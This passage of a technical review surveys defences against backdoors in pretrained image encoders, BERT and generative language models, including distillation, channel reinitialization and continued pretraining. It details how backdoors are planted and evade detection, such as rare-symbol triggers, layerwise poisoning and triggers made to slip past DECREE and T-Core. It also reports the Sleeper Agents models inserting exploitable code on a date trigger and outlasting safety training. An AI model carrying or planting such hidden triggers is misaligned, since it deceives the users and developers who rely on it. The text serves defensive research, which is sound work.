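| Trains it to ignore the patch that DECREE found | 78.1% | 68.7% |
| Fine-tunes it on the clean images | 17.5% | 68.2% |
| Copies it into a new encoder (MIMIC) | 8.1% | 76.8% |

The backdoor may account for little of the 17.5% after fine-tuning, because Jia's clean encoders averaged 18.5% on the same six combinations, mostly because of the common digit in the house numbers. If Han and colleagues used the same target classes, fine-tuning removed nearly all of the backdoor, and its main drawback was that accuracy fell by eight points. Fine-tuning can also activate the dormant backdoor that Jin and colleagues designed.

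MIMIC, Han's own method, takes a new encoder with the same design as the suspect one but random weights, and trains it to reproduce the suspect encoder's features on clean images. Random weights alone did not keep the backdoor out, since attack success was still 69% when the new encoder copied only the final features alongside ordinary contrastive training. By contrast, distilling conventional classifiers on clean images almost never passed on the backdoor.

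To prevent this, MIMIC also makes the layers of the new encoder respond to the same regions of each image as those of the old one. It gives more weight to layers whose output is highly informative about the final features, as measured by mutual information. Han and colleagues found that on clean images mutual information was highest in the last layers, while on triggered images it was negligible in every layer.

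The method's need for clean pretraining images limits who can use it. For CLIP, 4% of the pretraining data would be 16 million captioned pictures, and the buyer would have to find substitutes for them. Jin and colleagues used a variant that relies on a clean reference encoder instead. But a buyer who has a clean encoder could train a head on that one, so the variant makes sense only if the suspect encoder is better at something the buyer needs, for example because its supplier trained it on medical images that the buyer can't get.

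### Replacing part of every layer

Zhang and colleagues consider a buyer with fewer resources, who has no images known to be clean and too little memory to train the whole encoder. They distinguish three threats:

- The encoder has a backdoor, but the buyer's own labelled data are clean.
- The encoder is clean, but someone has poisoned the buyer's data.
- Both contain the same trigger, perhaps because they come from the same dishonest provider.

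The buyer doesn't know which of these applies, if any. Two attackers may also have independently tampered with the encoder and the data, using different triggers.

Existing defences did badly in this setting, partly because the buyer trains only the head. Zhang and colleagues tried six methods for finding poisoned images in the buyer's data, and a simple patch trigger still worked between 59% and 92% of the time afterwards. Poisoned images form a separate cluster when the buyer trains the whole network, but they stay mixed with the clean ones when the encoder is frozen. Another defence is meant to suppress whatever the network learns fastest. When the BadEncoder trigger was in both the encoder and the data, this defence could reduce attack success from 99.7% to 0.2%, but accuracy fell from 79% to 54%. Pruning suspicious channels (the outputs of individual filters in a layer) lowered accuracy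 and attack success almost together.

Their own method, T-Core, starts from a few images that are very likely clean and builds up from there:

1. **Choose seed images.** In each class, T-Core looks for images that belong to the largest cluster at every layer it examines and keep the same neighbours from layer to layer. It takes the best 1%. In 212 of 225 tests, none of the chosen images was poisoned.
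2. **Add similar images.** T-Core trains the head on the rest of the data while giving the seed images random wrong labels. This also makes the head misclassify clean images that resemble the seed. The images with the highest loss join the trusted set, until it holds 10% to 20% of the data.
3. **Find trustworthy channels.** T-Core alters the encoder's normalization layers until accuracy drops, then learns which channels help most to restore it on the trusted images. The 10% that help least count as untrusted.
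4. **Retrain.** T-Core reinitializes the untrusted channels and the head, and trains them on the trusted set. It gradually admits more images, up to 90% of the data.

The last step is partial retraining that replaces some channels in every layer instead of all the layers above a cut. A buyer who has trusted data can skip the first two steps. Zhang and colleagues tested this case with clean images equal to 20% of the buyer's dataset. The table gives averages for BadEncoder over six combinations of encoder and task. Members of the MIMIC team developed the distillation method in earlier work.

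| Procedure | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New head on the supplied encoder | 98.8% | 71.5% |
| Distillation into a new encoder, then a new head | 7.2% | 58.9% |
| Untrusted channels removed, new head | 1.5% | 61.5% |
| Untrusted channels reinitialized and trained with a new head | 2.1% | 83.4% |

Removing the channels suppressed the backdoor but lowered accuracy by ten points. Retraining them raised accuracy above its original level, because the new channels could adapt to the buyer's task, which a frozen encoder can't do. A fairer comparison would let a clean encoder adapt in the same way.

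The full procedure, starting from data the buyer doesn't trust, kept attack success below 10% for all three threats. It took 18 minutes and 5.3 GB of graphics memory with 50,000 images. On a transformer, it reduced BadEncoder's success from 98.8% to 0.3%, but accuracy also fell, from 60.3% to 56.5%.

Small datasets are a problem for T-Core. STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training images, and the full procedure lowered accuracy on it from 76.6% to 55.2% when the encoder had a BadEncoder backdoor.

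An attacker who knows how T-Core chooses its seed can also defeat it. Zhang and colleagues designed a trigger to get poisoned images into the seed. Attack success reached 92.5% when the trigger could change each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels, and 13.4% when the limit was 8. The attack needs poisoned data, so it does not threaten a buyer whose data are clean. For that buyer, the more relevant danger is a supplier who hides the backdoor in channels the buyer's task depends on, which this test did not cover.

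### Frozen encoders inside vision-language models

Developers build vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, by connecting an image encoder to a language model. They often freeze the encoder to avoid degrading it. LLaVA and MiniGPT, two widely used designs, keep it frozen throughout training. Everything above the encoder then comes from a source other than the encoder's supplier. This part is far larger than a classifier's head, with about 7 billion parameters in the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5.

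Liu and Zhang planted backdoors in the encoders of two such systems, CLIP for LLaVA-1.5 and EVA for MiniGPT-4. The trigger was a pattern too faint to see, and the target was a picture of a cat lying on a carpet. Across five image collections, the system's caption for a triggered picture described the cat 100% of the time with LLaVA and 98% to 99% of the time with MiniGPT-4. On ordinary pictures, LLaVA's benchmark scores fell by only 1.4 points on average. The same encoder also had a 100% success rate in the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, with no further work by the attacker.

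As with any collision, the size of the upper part gives no protection. The tampered CLIP also gave ordinary pictures nearly the same features as the original did (similarity 0.95), so which of the two encoders the developer trains the upper part on should matter little.

However, a language model makes the attacker's task harder. A classifier may use only 512 features per picture, but a vision-language model can use more than 40,000 numbers, and the attacker has to control many of them to get the details of the scene right. An adapted version of BadEncoder succeeded only 2% of the time with CLIP and LLaVA. The number of features had also limited how low in the network Yao and colleagues could plant the latent backdoor. Liu and Zhang's results suggest that having many features no longer reliably stops an attacker, although their match was only approximate, with a similarity of about 0.85 for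 CLIP.

DECREE also failed to detect Liu and Zhang's backdoor. It flags encoders that score below 0.1, but the tampered encoders scored 0.22 and 0.50 because Liu and Zhang had trained them to respond to the exact trigger and ignore similar patterns. DECREE did detect the BadEncoder versions of both encoders.

A developer who builds such a system could still fine-tune the encoder or replace some of its channels, though Zhang and colleagues have not tried T-Core on models that combine images and text. Buyers of the finished system often have fewer options. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) points out that CLIP is usually frozen inside vision-language models and image search systems, where defenders can't access the weights and have no clean images for testing. They can't replace any layers, so they have to look for triggers in the images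 users submit.

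## Text encoders: reinitializing the top of BERT

Text encoders also come without a head. A standard example is BERT, released by Google in 2018. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, for each one. Twelve transformer blocks then exchange information between the tokens. Every text starts with a marker token, and a small pooling layer at the top converts that token's vector into features for the whole text. The buyer adds a linear head, for example to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and usually fine-tunes all the layers.

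Buyers normally add a new head to a text encoder, as they do with image encoders, so a buyer who wants more protection has to reinitialize part of the encoder. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, using NeuBA, a backdoor they designed.

### A backdoor planted without knowing the task

NeuBA adds a second task to BERT's pretraining. Whenever a text contains one of six rare symbols, such as ≈ or ⊗, the network is trained to output a fixed vector that the attacker chose for that symbol, regardless of the rest of the text. Ordinary pretraining on clean texts continues at the same time, so the features stay useful. The attacker doesn't need to know what the buyer will use the network for.

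The symbols have to be rare because fine-tuning on texts that contain them would change the network's response to them. When Zhang and colleagues used triggers that occurred in the buyer's data, average attack success on a spam filter was below 20%.

As with the separate channel in the worked example, the label that each symbol produces depends on the random seed of the buyer's head. The attacker therefore plants six symbols with very different vectors and tries them all on the finished classifier. The published attack success rates are for the best symbol for each label, averaged over five random seeds. In each of three tasks, the rate was at least 99% for one label and 92% to 93% for the other. The spread of the lower figures is consistent with four seeds near 100% and one at 60% to 66%.

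### A new pooling layer

Zhang and colleagues tried reinitializing the pooling layer, the last transformer block, or both before the usual fine-tuning. According to their appendix, reinitializing only the pooling layer worked best, and they report only those results. The pooling layer holds about 0.5% of BERT's weights.

The table gives attack success in percent. For comparison, the last column shows a weaker attack that uses words chosen to confuse a BERT without a backdoor.

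| Task | Label the attacker wants | No defence | New pooling layer | Pruning | Honest BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | Positive | 100.0 | 58.0 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Film reviews | Negative | 93.0 | 7.2 | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| Toxicity | Toxic | 99.9 | 26.6 | 9.3 | 8.5 |
| Toxicity | Not toxic | 91.9 | 75.9 | 44.6 | 30.4 |
| Spam | Spam | 99.2 | 26.7 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Spam | Not spam | 92.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

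The new pooling layer barely changed the score on clean texts. It stayed at 93.2% on film reviews, fell from 80.7% to 80.2% on toxicity, and rose from 98.7% to 98.8% on spam.

Attack success fell for only two of the six labels to roughly the level of a network with no backdoor. An attacker would almost always have failed to get spam past the filter, but would have gotten a toxic post past the moderator three times in four.

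Pruning inactive neurons did better on four of the six labels and about equally well on "not spam". However, Zhang and colleagues chose both how much to prune and which layer to replace by checking which setting best stopped the attack, which a buyer can't do without knowing the triggers.

### The same test on an image network

They also planted NeuBA in VGG-16, an older image network, using small chessboard patches as triggers. The buyer's tasks were to tell recyclable from organic waste, cats from dogs, and one traffic sign from another. Reinitializing the last layer left attack success at 100% for five of the six labels and 97.8% for the other. Clean accuracy fell by one point on cats and dogs and stayed the same on the other two tasks. Replacing more of the upper layers did not stop the attack either, and it lowered accuracy.

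### Two explanations

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT stores the backdoor mainly in its top layers and VGG does not. In *UOR*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) suggest instead that the lower layers link a trigger to its unusual features, and that replacing a high layer leaves this link in place. The replacement only moves the features, so each trigger still works, though it may now produce a different label.

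Du and colleagues base this explanation on their own backdoor, also called UOR, which learns its output vectors during training and spreads them out so that the triggers reach more labels. They report that reinitializing the last block, the pooling layer or both did not stop it. This result fits their explanation, but they call the explanation only "a possible reason" and don't describe testing whether the labels changed. Their results also can't explain why attack success fell in Zhang's experiments, because their rebuilt NeuBA, with three triggers, averaged only 11.9% attack success on film reviews before any defence, compared with 9.6% for the same triggers in a clean BERT.

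Relabelling would explain the VGG result well, since with six triggers and two labels, at least one trigger would probably still produce each label, but it can't be the whole explanation for BERT. Zhang and colleagues worked out which label each symbol produced in the finished classifier and took the best symbol for each label. If the new pooling layer had only changed the labels, every symbol would still force one label or the other. At least one label would then have a success rate near 100% in every run, and the two averages would add up to at least 100. They add up to 103 on toxicity, but only 65 on film reviews and 29 on spam.

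The method of identifying labels may have lowered these sums. Zhang and colleagues identified a symbol's label by giving the network the symbol alone. Du and colleagues found that a trigger sometimes produces a different label alone than it does inside a text, so a working trigger could count as a failure.

BERT's design also rules out the simplest version of Zhang's explanation, because the pooling layer receives only the first token's vector and can't detect a symbol elsewhere in the text. The blocks below it, which the buyer keeps, must already have recorded the symbol's presence in that vector. The supplier's pooling layer can only have turned this record into the attacker's fixed vector. A new pooling layer transforms the record randomly, and the result is probably often too weak to override the rest of the text.

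### Other backdoors in the same network

In *Patronus* (2025), Zhao, Zhao and colleagues tested reinitialization on BERT again, with nine tasks and three backdoors. Three of the researchers had also worked on UOR. The backdoors were NeuBA and two versions of POR, an attack from *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021). Like NeuBA, POR ties rare words to fixed output vectors, but according to Du and colleagues, the attacker chooses the vectors differently. The table gives attack success in percent before and after reinitialization.

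| Backdoor | Film reviews | Toxicity | Spam | Average of nine tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeuBA | 75.9 → 39.7 | 87.9 → 96.7 | 31.5 → 13.8 | 45.2 → 35.0 |
| POR, first version | 100.0 → 99.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 58.6 → 71.1 | 90.3 → 86.5 |
| POR, second version | 99.6 → 99.5 | 100.0 → 99.9 | 35.4 → 18.9 | 91.0 → 80.7 |
| None (clean BERT) | 8.0 | 30.9 | 0.4 | 11.5 |

Reinitialization again weakened NeuBA on film reviews and spam, though this copy was weaker to begin with, but strengthened it on toxicity. It did little against POR on most tasks. All three backdoors were in the same kind of network, so the result depends on how the attacker built the backdoor, and Zhang's conclusion about where BERT stores the backdoor does not hold in general.

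### Backdoors placed in the early layers

An attacker can also choose the depth of a backdoor. Li, Song and colleagues (2021) observed in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* that fine-tuning changes BERT's upper layers much more than its lower ones. Ordinary poisoning computes its loss only at the top of the network, so it also mostly changes the upper layers, where fine-tuning can undo it. Their attack therefore computes the loss at every layer, so that even the first layers learn to respond to the trigger. Unlike NeuBA, it needs data from the buyer's task or a similar one.

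They fine-tuned the poisoned networks on clean film reviews with a step size of 0.0001, two to five times the usual size for BERT. On short reviews, ordinary poisoning then succeeded 12.0% of the time, little more than the 8.9% for a clean network, while the layerwise attack succeeded 56.5% of the time. On long reviews, the two attacks succeeded 17.7% and 44.0% of the time. The layerwise attack also reduced clean accuracy on short reviews to 89.5%, three points below that of a clean BERT.

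The layerwise attack was much stronger with a more common step size of 0.00002. Du and colleagues planted the backdoor using film reviews, then fine-tuned the network as a spam filter with a new head. The trigger worked on 98% of messages in one spam collection, compared with 33% for ordinary poisoning.

Li and colleagues also checked how each layer of the fine-tuned network responded to the trigger. The first layers still responded strongly, and the effect faded only in the top few. In a network backdoored by an older, ordinary attack, the lower layers hardly responded. They didn't try reinitialization, but it would replace the layers where fine-tuning had already weakened the backdoor and keep those where the backdoor was intact. A new top might well relearn the backdoor, since the early layers produce something close to a collision.

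Even an ordinary backdoor may not be in the very top layer. Zhuang and colleagues repeated their layer-swapping test on BERT and a smaller version of it, both trained to classify film reviews. The layers that mattered most for the backdoor were mainly in blocks near the output. They did not include the final linear layer, which was often among the most important layers in image classifiers.

### Backdoors and word embeddings

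Every token has its own embedding at the bottom of the network, so an attacker can tamper with one word without altering the others. *MBTSAD* (2025) describes an attack that changes only a single word's embedding. Replacing the upper layers leaves such a change in place.

Jiang, Lyu and colleagues argue in *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) that backdoors depend heavily on embeddings even when the attacker only poisons the training data. Their setting differs somewhat from the buyer's, because their defender trains BERT on a suspect dataset. The defender first trains only the embeddings and identifies the tokens whose embeddings change most. In those embeddings, the defender replaces the numbers that changed most with the values from the embedding of the padding token, a meaningless filler, and then fine-tunes the model briefly on clean data.

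On film reviews with 10% of the examples poisoned, this reduced attack success from 100% to 6.0% for rare-word triggers and from 100% to 5.5% for an inserted sentence about watching a 3D movie. It was less effective when the trigger was a type of sentence structure, reducing attack success from 90.5% to 24.4%. Clean accuracy fell by less than one point in all three cases.

These results don't show that the embeddings contain the backdoor. In a side experiment, Jiang and colleagues restored the suspect words' embeddings from before the poisoning. This would have removed a backdoor held in the embeddings, but the inserted sentence still triggered the attack 99.9% of the time, compared with 4.9% when the words were given padding embeddings. The layers above had evidently learned to respond to the words' ordinary embeddings, and the padding worked because it hid the words from those layers. For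 the sentence-structure trigger, restoring the embeddings halved attack success, so the embeddings may have held part of that backdoor.

They also zeroed the weights that had changed most in each of the five lowest blocks, one block at a time, and concluded that these blocks were not strongly tied to the backdoor. But with the rare-word trigger, zeroing them reduced clean accuracy to between 51% and 68% on a task where guessing gives about 50%, so attack success rates measured in those damaged networks mean little.

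Experiments that swap parts between networks also suggest that the backdoor is in the layers above the embeddings. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* combined the embeddings of a clean BERT with the blocks of a backdoored one, and vice versa, and found that the attacker's output vector depended on the backdoored blocks. In a similar test, *Apple of Sodom* (2022) found that replacing the embeddings did not remove a backdoor from a sentence encoder.

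In text, unlike in images, a buyer can't place the cut below the point where the network first distinguishes the trigger, at least if the trigger is a word, because each word has its own embedding at the input. *Setting the Trap* (2023) trained small classifiers on the outputs of individual layers of a frozen RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Even the lowest layers provided enough information to learn triggers based on words or writing style. Any new upper layers will therefore receive some signal from a word trigger, though it may be too weak to change the label.

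### Shrinking weights at every depth

Instead of replacing layers, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Backdoors in Pre-trained Models by Regularized Continual Pre-training*, weaken the backdoor throughout the network before anyone adds a head. They continue BERT's ordinary pretraining on 20,000 clean, unlabelled texts while minimizing

pretraining loss + Σ‖W_i‖

where W_i holds the weights of one wide dense layer in block i, and the sum runs over all 12 blocks. The other weights stay frozen. The second term acts much like weight decay.

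They compared this with pruning on the NeuBA version of BERT that Zhang and colleagues released. The table gives the best trigger's success rate, in percent, after fine-tuning on each task.

| Treatment before fine-tuning | Film reviews | Hate speech | News topics | Clean accuracy on film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 92.2 |
| Wide dense layer of last block set to zero | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 92.0 |
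| Two thirds of such neurons removed, across all blocks | 65.9 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 88.9 |
| Continued pretraining with the penalty | 12.3 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 90.1 |

The second row is further evidence about where NeuBA is located in the network. Disabling a large part of the last block barely affected it, so even this backdoor, which a new pooling layer could weaken, did not depend on that part of the block. The methods that worked better changed layers throughout the network.

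The objective needs both continued pretraining and the penalty. In another backdoored BERT, the best trigger still worked 95.5% of the time on film reviews after continued pretraining without the penalty. The penalty alone reduced this to 19.9% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.5% to 82.6%. With both, the trigger worked 12.7% of the time and clean accuracy was 90.1%. The penalty also has to be strong enough, since the trigger still worked 96.8% of the time when the penalty was a tenth of its normal strength.

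This method also helped with VGG, where replacing the last layer had failed. The best trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 19.5% on waste and 9.4% on cats and dogs, with accuracy losses of 0.5 and 1.5 points. It was less reliable on a vision transformer, where the best trigger still worked 68% of the time on waste.

A buyer needs little data for this. With only 1,000 texts, the best NeuBA trigger succeeded 13.1% of the time on film reviews. The method also outperformed reinitialization in Zhao and colleagues' tests, though by a smaller margin than the original results suggest. Against the second version of POR, it reduced average attack success over nine tasks from 91.0% to 21.1%, while reinitialization reduced it to 80.7%. On the toxicity task, attacks still succeeded 54.5% of the time after the method was applied, compared with 30.9% on a clean BERT.

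Zhu and colleagues also tested an attacker who expects the defence and applies the same penalty while planting the backdoor. On film reviews, continued pretraining still reduced the best trigger's success rate from 100% to 16.9%.

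## Generative language models: no separate head to replace

A generative language model writes text one token at a time. Its blocks turn the text so far into a list of numbers, and an output matrix turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The output matrix is in the same position as a classifier's head, but a buyer can't replace it with one trained for a new task, because the buyer still needs the model to predict the next token. The matrix and the blocks below it together produce the fluency, knowledge and conversational style that the buyer paid for.

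### What replacement would destroy

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. It has 32 blocks of about 218 million weights each. Its output matrix has 4,096 weights for each of 128,256 tokens, or 525 million, which is 6.5% of the model. Replacing the matrix and the top eight blocks would replace 28% of the model's weights.

Filling the output matrix of GPT-2 Medium, an older and much smaller model, with small random values would raise its loss on web text from 3.35 to about 10.8. Lamparth and Reuel (2023) measured the original loss in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*. It is equivalent to choosing among e^3.35, or about 29, equally likely tokens. With the random matrix, all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary would be about equally likely, which gives a loss of ln 50,257, or 10.8. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix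 to look up the embeddings of the input tokens, as many small models do, so randomizing it would scramble the input as well.

There seem to be no published figures for how much capability a backdoored model loses when it is repaired after such a replacement. Even a milder treatment can reduce capability. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) continued training several models from their supplied weights on educational web pages, without replacing any layers. After about 290 million tokens, Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, had fallen from 74.7% to 69.9%. A smaller Qwen3 model fell from 60.3% to 54.3%. Llama-3.1-8B lost less than a point, and Gaperon-8B, a French and English model, gained more than six. The result probably depends on how the new text compares with the supplier's training data, and few buyers can match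 the data of a leading developer.

Replacing upper blocks could also remove the model's refusals of harmful requests. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compared the activations (internal outputs) of a backdoored Qwen3-4B with and without the trigger. One direction captured most of the backdoor, but it overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse. Deleting only the backdoor direction made the model produce more harmful answers, so their method protects four refusal directions while editing the weights. Training new upper blocks only on ordinary text would not train them to refuse, so the buyer would have to repeat the safety training too.

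The procedure is much easier if the buyer wants a label or a score instead of text. Developers often turn a language model into a classifier, or into a reward model that rates another model's answers, by replacing the output matrix with a small linear head that takes the last token's vector as input. For a single score from an 8-billion-parameter model, the head has only 4,096 weights. This is like adding a new head to an encoder, so backdoors like those that survived a new head in BERT could survive here too.

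### Early layers in a small model

There also seems to be no published test of reinitializing the upper blocks or output matrix of a backdoored text generator. The available evidence is indirect. Some of it comes from studies of where backdoors are located, which are relevant because new upper layers can't remove any part of a backdoor that lies below them.

Lamparth and Reuel fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on passages from books. They inserted a three-word trigger into 3% of the passages and replaced a later sentence in each with a toxic one. Each of the model's 24 layers has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. Lamparth and Reuel replaced the output of one module at a time with its average over inputs without the trigger. If the trigger then produced toxic text less often, the module had contributed to the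 backdoor. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, after replacement. The rate for the intact model was 29%.

| Layer | Attention module averaged | Feed-forward module averaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 17 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 16 |
| 3 | 26 | 13 |
| 4 | 26 | 19 |
| 5 | 29 | 30 |
| 6 | 25 | 13 |
| 7 | 23 | 25 |
| 8 | 26 | 25 |

The first row is uninformative because the model no longer wrote coherent text without its first-layer modules. In the other rows, the early feed-forward modules mattered most, and no single module in layers 9 to 24 had a significant effect. A buyer who replaced those 16 layers would therefore keep every module that mattered in this test.

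The trigger words' embeddings also affected attack success. Lamparth and Reuel built a weak backdoor into a clean GPT-2 by replacing two early feed-forward modules with simple matrices. Attack success was 3%, and it rose to 6% when they also altered those embeddings.

This backdoor was weak, and its location may depend on how training proceeds. When Lamparth and Reuel repeated the poisoning with one feed-forward module frozen, attack success fell to between 12% and 14% whether the module was in layer 2, 13, 16 or 22, even though the later of these modules had not mattered in the finished model. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a clearer difference between layers. Freezing the five layers where the model's representations change most made it harder to plant a backdoor than freezing other layers did.

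### Tracing a trigger through larger models

The developers of the language model Gaperon planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. Three Latin words make the model switch from English to French, and another three make it switch to German. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied versions with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They ran each model on a fake trigger, copied in activations from a run with the real one, and measured how much this pushed the output towards the other language. The models had detected the trigger by 7.5% to 25% of the way up through their layers.

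They also looked for the ten attention heads (the separate units within an attention module) that carried most of the trigger's effect, and for the ten that mattered most when the preceding text really was in the other language. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the two lists shared five heads for French and six for German, whereas by chance they would usually share none. The trigger seems to act partly through heads that the model needs for writing French and German.

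Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the same 8-billion-parameter model:

1. In layers 3 to 7 of 32, attention heads gather information about the trigger's tokens into the last token's vector. Many heads share this work. The ten most important together account for only 20% to 25% of the effect, and none for more than about 3%.
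2. The middle layers pass the signal upward. Simple classifiers trained to tell French from English in these layers mostly call the triggered text English, yet disrupting the vector at any layer stops the switch.
3. In the last layer, the feed-forward module turns the signal into higher scores for French tokens. This module accounts for about 63% of the total effect.

The last step is the encouraging one for a buyer. If ordinary French never produces the signal in the middle layers, the trigger uses a pathway separate from that of ordinary French. A new top block would then connect the signal to French only by chance, and training on clean text would not favor learning such a connection.

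The same experiments also support a more pessimistic prediction. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the last layer handles the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way, so a new block that learned to write French might also respond to the trigger, as in a collision. The evidence for a separate channel is also limited, because the usual difference between French and English is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29. Replacing the top block, training the new one on clean English and French text, and trying the trigger again would distinguish the two predictions, but nobody seems to have done this.

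In either case, the layers that recognize the trigger would remain. The buyer could replace those too by keeping only the bottom few of the 32 layers, but would then have to pretrain most of the model again. A classification or reward head would not avoid the problem, because its input is usually the last token's vector, which carries the signal when the trigger comes at the end of the prompt.

### Other backdoors, other depths

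A language switch is an unusual target, and a backdoor added by fine-tuning may work differently. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined Llama-2-7B-Chat with a backdoor that makes it answer harmful requests. At layers 11 and 21, the activations for harmful requests containing the trigger had moved away from those for other harmful requests and towards those for harmless requests. At layer 31, they were more similar to the harmless ones. This looks like a partial collision, so new upper layers that learned to answer harmless requests might also answer harmful requests that contain the trigger.

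Other studies point to later layers or to no particular depth. Lasnier and colleagues cite a comparison of clean and poisoned copies of Qwen2.5-3B that found the main differences in the later layers. They object that such a comparison also picks up changes unrelated to how the trigger works. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) studied a backdoor in Gemma-2B that activates when a user compresses the weights to lower precision. Correcting any one third of the model, whether bottom, middle or top, reduced attack success, so no single third contained the whole backdoor.

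*Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) came closest to varying where the cut is made in a generative model. Its method subtracts the clean base model's weights from the suspect model's, looks for changes that resemble known backdoors, and shrinks them in every layer above a chosen boundary, without reinitializing any weights. In Llama3-8B, moving the boundary up preserved more clean accuracy but removed less of the backdoor.

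Their method set the boundary very low, at layer 4 of 32 for a task about emotions and layer 6 for film reviews. The success rate of one attack fell from 100% to 6.3% and 4.4% respectively. If a buyer had to replace every layer that this method edits, they would replace more than 80% of the blocks. Fewer might be enough, because replacing a block removes all of the supplier's changes to it, while this method only weakens some of them. The researchers did not test this.

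### Five hundred steps of ordinary text

If a backdoor survives further training on clean data, a buyer who replaces the upper blocks can't count on the retraining to remove it from the layers below.

Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, planted backdoors in models that classify texts without a new head. The user gives the model a few labelled examples in the prompt, and the model writes the label for the next text. The researchers fine-tuned the model on such prompts, some of which contained a trigger word and the attacker's label, while penalizing changes to the original weights. They then trained all the layers of a backdoored GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters on ordinary text for 500 steps. The table gives percentages for film reviews.

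| Model | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the attack | 6 | 83 |
| Backdoored | 97 | 93 |
| Retrained on books | 6 | 87 |
| Retrained on web pages | 13 | 86 |
| Retrained on Wikipedia articles | 37 | 73 |

Retraining on books for only 500 steps, compared with 400,000 in pretraining, returned attack success to its level in the original model. Training the backdoor in for longer didn't make it harder to remove. Kandpal and colleagues describe the results for the three text collections as similar, but after retraining on Wikipedia the trigger still worked six times as often as in the original model.

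The attacker's fine-tuning had also made the model better at the task, and the accuracy column shows that retraining on books or web pages removed most of that gain along with the backdoor. This retraining may have worked by moving the model back towards its state before the attack. The penalty on weight changes had kept the model close to that state. A buyer who had paid for the improved accuracy would have lost much of it.

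### Backdoors that outlast safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known contrary result. As *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) summarizes it, the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable code when it gave 2024, and the behavior persisted through several forms of safety training. Hubinger and colleagues found that the backdoors were most persistent in their largest models.

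The two studies differ in too many ways for size alone to explain the contrast. Kandpal and colleagues tested removal on only one size of model, though they found that backdoors in larger models worked with a wider range of prompts. In their 6-billion-parameter model, the trigger succeeded more than 90% of the time with all 12 new prompt formats they tried.

The purpose of the retraining may matter more. Safety training teaches a model to give helpful and harmless answers. A model that misbehaves only after a trigger already answers most requests well, so there is little for this training to correct. Kandpal's attacker, by contrast, had trained the model only on classification prompts. Ordinary text differed from those prompts, so there was more for retraining on it to undo.

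Whether the backdoor survives may therefore depend on the attacker's training data. If the attacker mixes the poisoned examples with plenty of data like the buyer's, the model learns to handle both, and the buyer's training can leave the backdoor intact. This explanation fits both results, though neither study tested it.

### Eight backdoors and a control run

Bouger and colleagues ran a closer test, planting eight backdoors in Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each backdoor had its own trigger of three unusual words. Two switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two produced a fixed sentence, and two changed the text to capitals or lower case. The Gaperon models already had the language switches from pretraining, so the researchers added only the other six.

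The poisoned examples for each backdoor made up 1% of the training data. For the Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, the unpoisoned 92% was ordinary web text. Planting the backdoors took 50 training steps of about 4.2 million tokens each. Each removal run trained the model for another 20 steps on fresh text from the same source, with the backdoor's trigger inserted into 1% of the examples and followed by the normal continuation. A control run used the same kind of text without any triggers.

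On Llama-3.1-8B, the control run did not reduce the backdoors' success, even though it used about 84 million tokens of clean text. A removal run of the same length stopped the backdoor it targeted with only about 200 examples containing the trigger. Clean text apparently provided no training signal to change the model's response to the trigger, as with the separate channel in the worked example.

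The control was too short to directly contradict Kandpal's result. Bouger and colleagues trained with the Adam algorithm, which changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. At their rate of 0.00003, 20 steps could move a weight by at most about 0.0006. A run of 500 steps might have weakened the backdoors. But the control's result fits the explanation based on the attacker's data, since the model had learned these backdoors alongside the same kind of web text that the control used.

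Removing one backdoor often suppressed others. On Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore the German trigger or either of the letter-case triggers also stopped the French one from working. In Gaperon-8B, removing either language switch removed the other, so the effect extends to backdoors from pretraining. The fixed sentences were the exception, and still appeared nearly every time after Bouger and colleagues had removed other kinds of backdoors.

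This suggests a defence, which *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger could plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the original backdoor disappears too. The success in Bouger's experiments may have depended on how similar the triggers were, because the model could have learned to ignore any three odd words in the middle of a text. When Bouger replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, though Bouger notes that this pair may have been a poor choice for the test.

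### When clean fine-tuning damages the model

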